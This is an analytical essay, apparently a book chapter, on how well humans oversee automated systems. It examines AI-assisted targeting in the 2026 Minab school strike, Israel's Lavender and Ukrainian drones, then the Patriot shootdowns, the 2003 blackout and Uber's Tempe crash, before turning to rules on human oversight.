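Waymo's remote workers answer questions about a street they can see on live video, but an officer who approves an air strike on a building may have only a database entry that an analyst wrote years earlier and satellite pictures of about the same age. Software can now quickly turn thousands of such entries into a ranked list of targets. The United States used such software in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That morning a missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

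### What the Maven Smart System does

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces it to a Pentagon project that began in 2017, when drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Maven puts on one map the information that staff previously had to collect from eight or nine separate systems, sometimes as printouts. In 2024, the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

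Image-recognition models search drone video and satellite pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts review the labels. A user can then select a target, and Maven ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, based on constraints such as time, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. A language model answers questions, summarises documents and looks for patterns in thousands of detections. When the war began, this model was Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon has been replacing it since Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

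During the planning for Iran, Maven also suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In Baum and Laux's terms, this approval is a gate, but the officer who gives it sees targets that software has often chosen and ranked.

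### From a database entry to a strike

For a fixed site such as a naval base, the most important judgement comes long before anyone opens Maven. The process runs roughly like this:

1. Specialised analysts identify a building as military, often years ahead, and enter it in a database that the Defense Intelligence Agency maintains. Each entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it up to date.
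2. Planners use Maven to turn the database into a target list, sometimes with Claude's help. They can sort the list by distance or by the chance of destroying the target, according to Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a repost of a Guardian article.
3. Analysts may check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. This step, called target vetting, is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times.
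4. Legal advisers review the target and a commander approves it, usually a three-star officer.
5. In the last 24 to 48 hours, reviewers look at the targets again. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software that compares satellite pictures pixel by pixel, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.
6. After the strike, analysts assess the damage.

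People take part at every step, but an entry may go unreviewed from the day an analyst creates it until somebody considers a strike. Everyone who handles it later starts from the same description. A lawyer who reads that a building belongs to a navy will conclude that it is a lawful target, and will be right if the description is true. As with the stale record in the flood centre, adding reviewers helps little unless one of them looks at something other than that description.

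The last review before the strike could supply that fresh look, but the reviewers call for the image-comparison software only after they have noticed an anomaly themselves. It would be more useful to run the software on every target and send people those that have changed.

### What Maven saves

The best-known evidence of Maven's efficiency comes from army exercises in 2023 and 2024. The 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the Iraq war targeting cell, widely regarded as the most efficient in US history, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSIS also credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before.

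Most of the staff reduction seems to come from automating clerical work. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first directed the project, said that people used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that was true of the Iraq cell, its 2,000 members did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. The 20 people using Maven could do at most a third as much themselves. The comparison is rough because software now does some of the analysis, but a smaller staff can mean less human attention to each target even when the software mainly replaces clerical work.

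Speed is also much better documented than accuracy, as it was in the Air Force's planning sprints. Katrina Manson reported in Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven was right about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so these figures don't show how accurate Maven is today. They also don't measure what mattered in Minab, because a program can correctly identify every building in a picture without detecting that one of them has become a school.

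The military value of so many strikes is uncertain too. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States had hit 13,000 targets after a month, but Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible, and that leaders have mistaken speed and scale for victory. The military justifies quick approvals by what the extra strikes achieve, so if the thousandth target adds little, waiting for someone to check it would sacrifice little military value.

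### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school shared a block with a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security, a law journal, describes the Guard's buildings there as a lawful military target. The school building had once been part of the base, but its surroundings had changed long before the war.

| Date | What satellite images or analysts recorded |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The building and the base are in one compound |
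| By 2016 | A barrier separates them and the school has its own entrance |
| 2017 | Google Earth shows an outdoor play area |
| 2019 | A US analyst notes the change of use |
| December 2025 | People are playing in the schoolyard |

On 28 February, a school day, teachers telephoned parents to fetch their children after hearing that bombs were falling on Tehran. Some parents were already there when the explosions began. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that several weapons hit at least five buildings in the compound. One was a public health clinic that had also once belonged to the base. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) dates the clinic's separation from the base to around 2024, while the Post dates it to 2022. The damage to the clinic may mean that planners were using an old outline of the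 whole base, though no investigator has said publicly how it came to be hit.

The evidence of American responsibility is strong. A video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile striking near the school, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. A preliminary US military assessment also found the United States at fault. President Trump has said he does not think the United States was responsible, and the Pentagon has not published its findings.

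Counts of the dead range from 157 to 182. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 victims by name, including 123 children, 26 school staff and five parents, and puts the total between 157 and 168. A United Nations mission also reported 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Citing Iranian state media, the Associated Press gives a toll of 168, while the Post reported at least 175 in March. CNN later reported 168 children and 14 adults. Some reporters may have mistaken a total of 168 deaths for the number of children killed. Airwars' list is the firmest evidence, but the toll would be higher if the group missed anyone.

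### How the old entry survived

The analyst who spotted the change in 2019 recorded it in a digital intelligence tool not linked to the official target database. According to The Decoder's summary, analysts reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody corrected the entry. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who develop targets did not know the building was a school. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

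The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the barrier, the separate entrance and the play area had existed for at least two years, so the age of the imagery does not fully explain the mistake. A reviewer who checked such a picture to see whether a naval building was still standing would have concluded that it was. To recognise the school, the reviewer would have had to ask what the building was used for or compare the picture with one from 2013.

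Evidence of the error also existed outside the military's files. Albergotti writes that an internet search could have prevented the strike, and that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. But someone had to doubt the entry enough to check it against public sources.

Three people told CNN that the databases contained warnings that the intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date and that analysts had to verify it before use. Two of them said that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency", according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the software the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

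*知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, gives more of CNN's account. It reports that Pentagon leaders pressed for targets in the last days before the war, and that the analysts first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most threatened American forces. Many less important targets, including the school, still had old information when the bombing started, some of it from ten years earlier.

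It was reasonable to begin with the launchers, which can move and shoot. The less important targets could wait, because a building that has stood on a base for decades will still be there a week later. Waiting makes strikes on a base somewhat less effective, since troops and equipment leave once a war begins, but the commanders could have held back only the entries that nobody had verified and struck the others.

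Checking all the targets might also have been feasible. If one analyst needs half an hour to compare recent pictures of a site with old ones and search for it online, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, or one 12-hour day for 42 people. The half hour is a guess, and difficult sites would take longer, but the planners had weeks, during which hundreds of sites were being added to the list. They may not have had enough analysts. One person familiar with the process told the Post that the volume could have overwhelmed the analysts at Central Command. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He still saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

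Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that included the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. If the command did vet the site, the vetting failed in the same way as the earlier reviews, and making vetting compulsory would not be enough.

### Human error or too much trust in software

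In the first weeks, officials mostly blamed people. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and suspected ordinary human error. A former senior defence official told the Post that he would be surprised if the site had not been on a target list before Maven. A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed analysts who had missed the changes in the images or had failed to record public information about the school. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than the analysts did.

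Later reports attributed a larger role to the software. In September, Bloomberg reported that an internal Pentagon review blamed old intelligence, late updates to satellite imagery and excessive trust in AI, according to a summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (*Bloomberg*, 2026). EconoTimes, also citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

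These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. An analyst can misclassify a building, software can pass the error on with coordinates and a priority, and an officer can trust the result because the system is usually right. Albergotti's sources explain how the error began but not why nobody caught it. Petraeus's statement does not explain that either, because the arrangement already requires a human decision, and it remains unclear what the human checked before making it.

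CNN's account is harder to reconcile with the review's finding of excessive trust. Officers who followed Maven because they assumed its information was current showed automation bias, but those who saw the warnings and went ahead had decided to accept the risk. Training might help the first group, but the second already knew what they would have learned in training. A better safeguard for them would be software that keeps an unverified building off the strike list until a named officer signs for the exception.

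Most of the people who gave these accounts spoke anonymously, and many had a reason to shift the blame, since commanders look better if the tool misled them and analysts look better if they gave a warning. Maven's records could settle much of this. They may show whether anyone opened a picture of the building, how long the approval took, and how many of the system's suggestions officers rejected that day. If officers approved nearly all of them within seconds, that would support the finding of excessive trust. Missing information would be a better explanation if they rejected many suggestions but still approved the school as a target.

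A general from outside Central Command submitted an initial report in April, but the command had not released it by October. Cohen's sources also say that the command had not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the images and other intelligence about a strike. They called this unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation replaced that stage and needed more time because the failures went back years. But Central Command shared what it had learned from interviews with only a handful of officers while others were still choosing targets in the same war. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

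### The staff who looked for civilians

US commands also had specialists who looked for civilians near targets. They helped compile "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and religious sites, and suggested smaller weapons where people lived close by. Their work gave commanders a source of information separate from the target database.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by 90%, according to NPR. A US official told NPR that Central Command had only one person working on civilian casualties. The command's spokesman denied this but would not give a number, TribLIVE reported. Wes Bryant, who used to assess civilian harm at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, said the cuts also stopped the center's work on the no-strike lists.

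The cuts probably removed one of the better chances of catching the error, but they did not cause it. The school had its own entrance by 2016, while the center began work only after Congress ordered its creation in late 2022. Bryant said that the Pentagon knew the no-strike list was out of date when he worked there. A fully staffed team might have reached Minab in time, or it might have been busy with larger cities.

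Efficiency figures miss the harm prevented by removing a school from a target list. Managers can count a targeting cell's output, such as targets per day or per officer, and a team that removes a school lowers that count. If Central Command judged its staff by output, it would cut that team first.

### Using AI to check the list

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Some experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times wanted software to compare every target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatches to a person.

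Such a check would produce many false alarms, but people would have time to examine them. Suppose that 1% of 13,000 targets, or 130, are civilian buildings. A comparison that detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would raise about 760 flags, of which 117 would be correct. At half an hour each, examining them all would take 380 hours, or a month of full-time work for two or three analysts. The cardiac-arrest dispatchers in Copenhagen had to judge each alert within seconds, whereas a planner can usually take an unverified building off tomorrow's list and put it back later.

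The other 13 civilian buildings would still not be flagged, most likely because they appear on no public map. The enemy could also add a false school to a map to protect a barracks. Someone should therefore check recent images whenever a building is flagged, and the absence of a flag should not count as confirmation that a target is military. The Minab school was easy to find on the internet, so a simple search would probably have been enough to identify it.

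Corrections also have to reach the official database. The analyst in 2019 had already found the error that the new software is meant to find, but the finding stayed in a tool that the target planners did not use. If an AI check removes a school from one day's strike list but leaves the old entry in the database, the school can reappear on the next list, and planners would depend on the check catching it every time.

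Faster systems also leave people less time for review, and the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that many analysts expect more errors as a result. The risk depends on how the military uses the hours it saves. An analyst who no longer has to copy data between nine systems could spend that time examining doubtful entries, but in the first days of the war the pressure was to produce more targets.

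### Civilian harm before and after Maven

Maven had helped find targets for more than eight years before the war in Iran. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, describes a case from Syria in 2019. While American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. The men in the vehicle were farm workers on their way home, according to the one who survived. He lost an arm, and his two friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

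If his account is right, Maven's image recognition correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to conclude that it was a threat. A detection changes what a commander in the middle of a raid has to decide, even though it does not show who is inside a car. Without it, the soldiers might never have noticed the farm workers. In Syria the information was only moments old but nobody had time to find out what it meant, whereas at Minab people trusted old information about a fixed site.

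Shabibi also compares civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Airwars reports that harm increased and that it found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm. Somalia is a sensible place for this comparison because the developers trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. One of the project's leaders described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

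The comparison cannot show that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that used its algorithms is still secret, so the comparison mixes strikes made with and without AI. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. Looser rules can raise civilian deaths by allowing more strikes, even if each strike is no more dangerous than before. They can also raise deaths per strike, whatever software officers use, by allowing attacks when civilians are nearby.

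A fairer test would compare similar strikes under the same rules, with and without Maven. The months between the rule change and Maven's arrival could help to separate the effect of the rules from that of Maven, although they would contain few strikes. Maven might even have prevented some deaths that the looser rules would have caused. The Somali evidence is more useful against the claim that AI makes strikes safer for civilians. Anyone who makes that claim should be able to point to a place where civilian harm fell, and it did not fall in Somalia, one of the first countries where the military used Maven.

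### Lavender

Israel's Lavender system selects people, rather than buildings, as targets. Yuval Abraham described it in *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, after talking to six intelligence officers. They said the software rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. Some spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

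The check of a target's sex used separate evidence, since an officer could listen to the person's voice, but it could expose only one kind of mistake. The armed groups had no women, so a woman on the list was an obvious error. A male civil defence worker or a male relative with a militant's old telephone would pass. If 10% of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake, and a tenth of those 3,700 were women, a perfect check of sex would still have left 3,330 people wrongly listed.

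The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The officers and the army may partly have been describing different things, since staff under pressure may not carry out the examinations that the rules require. The army could answer the charge by publishing how often analysts rejected a name and what evidence they looked at.

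Twenty seconds is sometimes long enough. An intelligence officer who had followed a Hamas commander for months might need only a moment, like the AtomicOrchid coordinator who had already considered an assignment. But no officer can have followed tens of thousands of people, so for most names on such a list the 20 seconds would be the whole examination.

### Ukraine's drones

Makers of attack drones in Ukraine have added software that can fly the final approach to a target, because jamming often breaks the link between drone and pilot at that stage. People still decide whether to strike, but once the pilot has found a target on live video and locked the software onto it, the drone steers itself. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) reports that this kind of autonomy raises the share of drones that hit their target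 from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

The pilot in this arrangement has a better chance of catching an error than someone approving names or buildings from a list, because the pilot looks at one target at a time, in a picture that is seconds old, and the software does not propose the target. The pilot can still misjudge a blurred image, particularly when soldiers and civilians drive similar cars. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that, after Minab, a Ukrainian drone developer warned that the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

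However, the pilot's control can end before impact. If a child runs towards the vehicle after the software has locked on, the pilot can call off the attack only if the link still works, and the makers added the software because it often does not. If the link fails, the human is out of the loop for the last seconds of the attack. The pilot's decision is more likely to still fit the scene if the drone locks on from 300 metres than from several kilometres, because less time passes before impact. Makers who extend the range to protect drones from jamming therefore also allow more time for the scene to change after the pilot last sees it.

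## Accidents in which a person was meant to catch the machine's error

The crew of a Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, may have to stop its computer from firing at the wrong target. In 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft. Investigators have finished examining these shootdowns, the North American blackout of the same year, and the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

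### Two friendly aircraft

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who began studying Patriot in the late 1970s, thought the mode suited Safeguard but not Patriot, which operates at lower altitudes where friendly aircraft also fly.

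During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had to defend against ballistic missiles. They had no orders to shoot down aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The operators saw the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. To check those conclusions, they relied on a system that sends coded signals to aircraft and waits for a friendly reply. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that this system "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Batteries also had weak links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters.

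Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, according to the British accident summary quoted in The Register (2004). The Patriot fired, and both airmen died. The Patriot crew had little time to question the computer. An American general later described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

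Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they kept the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. In Baum and Laux's terms, they had put a gate in front of an automatic weapon. When radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen, the officer directing several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The order opened the gate, and the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker locked onto a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot, Nathan White, died.

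The Defense Science Board blamed the identification system, the poor exchange of data between air-defence units, and a largely automatic mode of operation in which crews were trained to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft flew 41,000 missions. Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, including the two aircraft. The system shot down about one friendly flight in 20,000, but nearly one in five of its engagements was a mistake. Crews needed to know how few real targets there were to judge how far to trust a warning, as with alarms about rare faults.

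The Army had prepared its Patriot crews badly for this. It acknowledged in a briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. According to Hawley, the Army was so pleased with Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War that it cut training and put less experienced people on the crews. He had warned against relying on the automatic mode in a paper he wrote in 1992. After the shootdowns, an Army investigator told him that the paper had predicted everything.

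The Air Force responded to the second shootdown by forbidding Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile, but no more came, so the rule did no harm. The Army added checks on decisions to fire and began teaching operators to question the computer's classifications. In 2017 Hawley still thought the courses were too short, and operators were still moving to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new software, crews made the same kinds of mistake as before when events didn't follow the script.

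### An alarm system that failed silently

On 14 August 2003, operators at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy had to keep the grid within its limits. If a line went out of service, they had 30 minutes to make the grid safe against the next failure. They relied on alarms to learn that a line was out. The times below are from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

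| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls after its last valid alarm |
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring utility, calls about a line that briefly disconnected; FirstEnergy has no alarm for it |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails, 13 minutes after the main one; computer staff get an automatic page but do not tell the control room |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and disconnects while carrying 44% of its rated load |
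| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server and think they have fixed it; the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | A second major line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:41 | A third does the same |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that "we've got something seriously sick" |
| 15:45 | The shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 16:06 | A fourth major line disconnects and the failures spread beyond Ohio |

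The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people. The operators had an hour between the loss of the first major line and the loss of the fourth, but they spent most of it unaware of any problem. Investigators calculated that cutting 1,500 MW of demand in the Cleveland-Akron area before 16:06 would have prevented the wider blackout. That was about 22% of the area's demand, but only 2.4% of the demand the whole region eventually lost. At 15:42 the operators still had 24 minutes to make the cut, but FirstEnergy had no automatic way of doing so and could disconnect few customers remotely.

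Apart from the alarms, most of the control room's software kept collecting accurate measurements, and an operator who knew that the alarms had failed could have searched the displays for lost lines. This would have been slow, because the room had no wall map of the grid and screens that normally refreshed within three seconds sometimes took nearly a minute.

The operators also had evidence that did not depend on their computers. AEP called repeatedly about the same line, a nuclear plant called three times about disturbances, and regional coordinators called about overloads. The operators trusted their alarms, which had not sounded, more than the callers, and one operator attributed the trouble to "somebody else's problem".

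It was reasonable to doubt the first call. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one caller in 100 is mistaken and the alarm system is dead one time in 1,000. When a single caller contradicts the alarms, a mistaken caller is about ten times as likely as a dead alarm system. But two callers who don't share information would both be mistaken only one time in 10,000, so after a second call a dead alarm system is about ten times as likely as two mistaken callers. The operators therefore needed to put the calls together, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that they rarely shared such clues. They sat in separate rooms and kept separate handwritten logs.

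The regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided a second check. An analyst there had switched off a monitoring program's automatic runs to fix a problem, then went to lunch without switching them back on. Missing data about another line caused further trouble, and the program was effectively out of use from 12:15 until 16:04.

The official causes of the August 2003 blackout were FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own grid, its operators' poor situation awareness, its failure to cut back trees, and weak support from the regional coordinators. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the industry's reliability council, traces the blackout to decisions by people and organisations and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. The alarm software had failed before, but FirstEnergy had no way to warn operators when it failed and no procedure for testing it after a repair.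 Its operators had never practised for an emergency in a simulator.

NERC then required FirstEnergy to be able to cut 1,500 MW within ten minutes, and to check every ten minutes whether the grid could survive another failure. It also required at least five days of emergency training for operators across the industry. The task force made 46 recommendations, and Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that the first was to replace voluntary reliability guidelines with mandatory rules. Congress provided for such rules in 2005.

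### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The operator in the driving seat had to watch the road the whole time, and Uber required her to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake. She had completed three weeks of training and supervised the car on this route 73 times before.

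The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the car and the operator did.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
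| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle"; predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle; predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "other" and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises the danger but holds off braking for a second, without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | Looking at the road |
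| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

Uber's software did not account for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her movement, so it kept treating her as a stationary object or as traffic in the next lane. Uber had added the one-second pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently when it didn't need to. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, and Uber expected the operator to deal with everything else.

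The car came with Volvo's emergency braking, but Uber's system disabled it because the two sets of radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with its emergency braking on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The alert sounded when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg, so the operator could have prevented the crash only by watching the road. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 97 feet at 44 mph before braking, and the police estimate of the car's grip on that road implies that the car needed another 70 feet to stop. The operator would therefore have had to notice Herzberg about 2.6 seconds before impact to stop in time. Herzberg appears in the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour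 could see much further than the camera. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash. She said she had been using the car's tablet, but she had not touched it for 19 minutes, and phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising operators poorly and doing too little to prevent complacency, and Arizona for weak oversight of testing. Uber had stopped using a second operator in each car, and it rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown what the remaining operator was doing.

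After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, monitored operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's emergency braking available during tests. Its new software also kept an object's movement history when it reclassified the object. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that this version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Arizona still had not introduced a safety review for test permits when the NTSB finished its report.

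### Why the same remedy would not have worked

The Patriot crews trusted the machine too much, much as students in the laboratory obeyed false instructions. FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms as a sign that all was well. The Tempe operator had largely stopped watching after many uneventful trips, so she was not relying on any particular output. Training people to question a classification might help a Patriot crew, but it would not help an operator who is looking at a phone.

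These accidents did not all call for more human control. The Defense Science Board wanted it for Patriot, with good reason. In Tempe, however, the most reliable protection would have been the automatic brakes that Uber had disabled. Ohio's operators already had control but did not know they needed to cut demand, which an automatic system might have done when voltages fell.

Extra time also doesn't help unless something prompts the person to use it. The Ohio operators had an hour and several independent sources, far more than a Patriot crew, but they had no reason to check those sources until they doubted the alarms. Uber's car could have prompted its operator. It changed its classification of Herzberg several times in the three seconds after it first detected her, a sign that its classification was unreliable. An alert at the first change, 5.2 seconds before impact, would have left the operator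 twice the time she needed. But it might also have sounded so often on ordinary trips that operators ignored it, which Uber could have checked using its recordings of earlier drives.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones* that people often blame an automated system's failure on the nearest human, who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the operator similarly absorbs the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

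The F/A-18 case fits this well. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order because, in its view, he should have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and an example of hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Tornado case fits less well. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed the aircraft's faulty transponder and said the Patriot crew had followed procedures. The blackout is a counterexample, since investigators held organisations mostly responsible even though the operators had dismissed one warning after another.

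In the Tempe case, only the operator faced criminal charges. A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. The next year a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Nobody was charged for disabling the brakes, removing the second operator or leaving the videos unwatched, though Arizona suspended Uber's tests and the company reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family.

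A strong objection to saying that the operator in Tempe had little control is that she was negligent. She could have taken over at any moment by touching the brake, and nobody made her stream a television show. One way to judge this is to ask whether a careful person in the same position would probably have made the same mistake. A careful officer may well have given the same order to bring the launchers to ready. A careful operator in Tempe would also have had lapses of attention after months of uneventful driving, but would not have spent a third of the trip looking down.

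But her negligence does not reduce Uber's responsibility. The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". If it is typical, a company that puts hundreds of people in that seat should expect some of them to become distracted too, and replacing one such operator with another does not remove the danger. Elish's idea therefore describes how the courts distributed punishment in Tempe better than it describes how much control the operator had.

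### What accident reports cannot show

All three investigations describe people who failed to catch an error, because errors that people catch seldom cause accidents. If machines made 1,000 dangerous errors, investigators would write ten reports if operators caught 990 of them and 500 reports if operators caught only half, but in both cases every report would describe a human failure. Accident reports can therefore explain how supervision breaks down, but not how often it works.

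An operator's intervention can be recorded as an accident. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In one, an operator took over to avoid an oncoming car that had entered the test car's lane, and hit a parked car instead. The operator may have prevented a head-on collision. Without the parked car, the intervention would not have been recorded among these incidents.

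Harmless lapses go unreported too, which makes human supervision look better than it is. The Tempe operator looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before her car hit Herzberg. This is known only because the crash led investigators to the video. FirstEnergy's alarms had also failed on earlier days without causing a blackout, and there were stories of Patriots nearly firing on friendly aircraft in 1991.

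Better evidence of how well people catch a machine's errors has to come from routine operation. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators marked on a tablet whether each takeover was a response to danger. The company could have replayed those takeovers in a simulator to estimate how many crashes its operators had prevented. It could also have checked a random sample of the videos of operators to see how often they were not watching the road.

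## What laws and military rules require of the human

Most rules on human oversight require only that a person be present or be capable of certain things, such as understanding a system and stopping it. Uber's test car in Tempe had a trained operator in the driving seat, so it would have satisfied any rule that required only presence. The strictest rules require demonstrated performance, meaning test results showing that people overseeing the system do catch errors.

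### Counting operators and testing them

US rules for conventional nuclear plants set minimum staffing levels. A plant with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two other licensed operators on each shift. A senior operator must always be in the control room, and someone with a licence must always be at the controls. An inspector can use the rota to check that these staffing requirements are met, but not whether the operators are paying attention.

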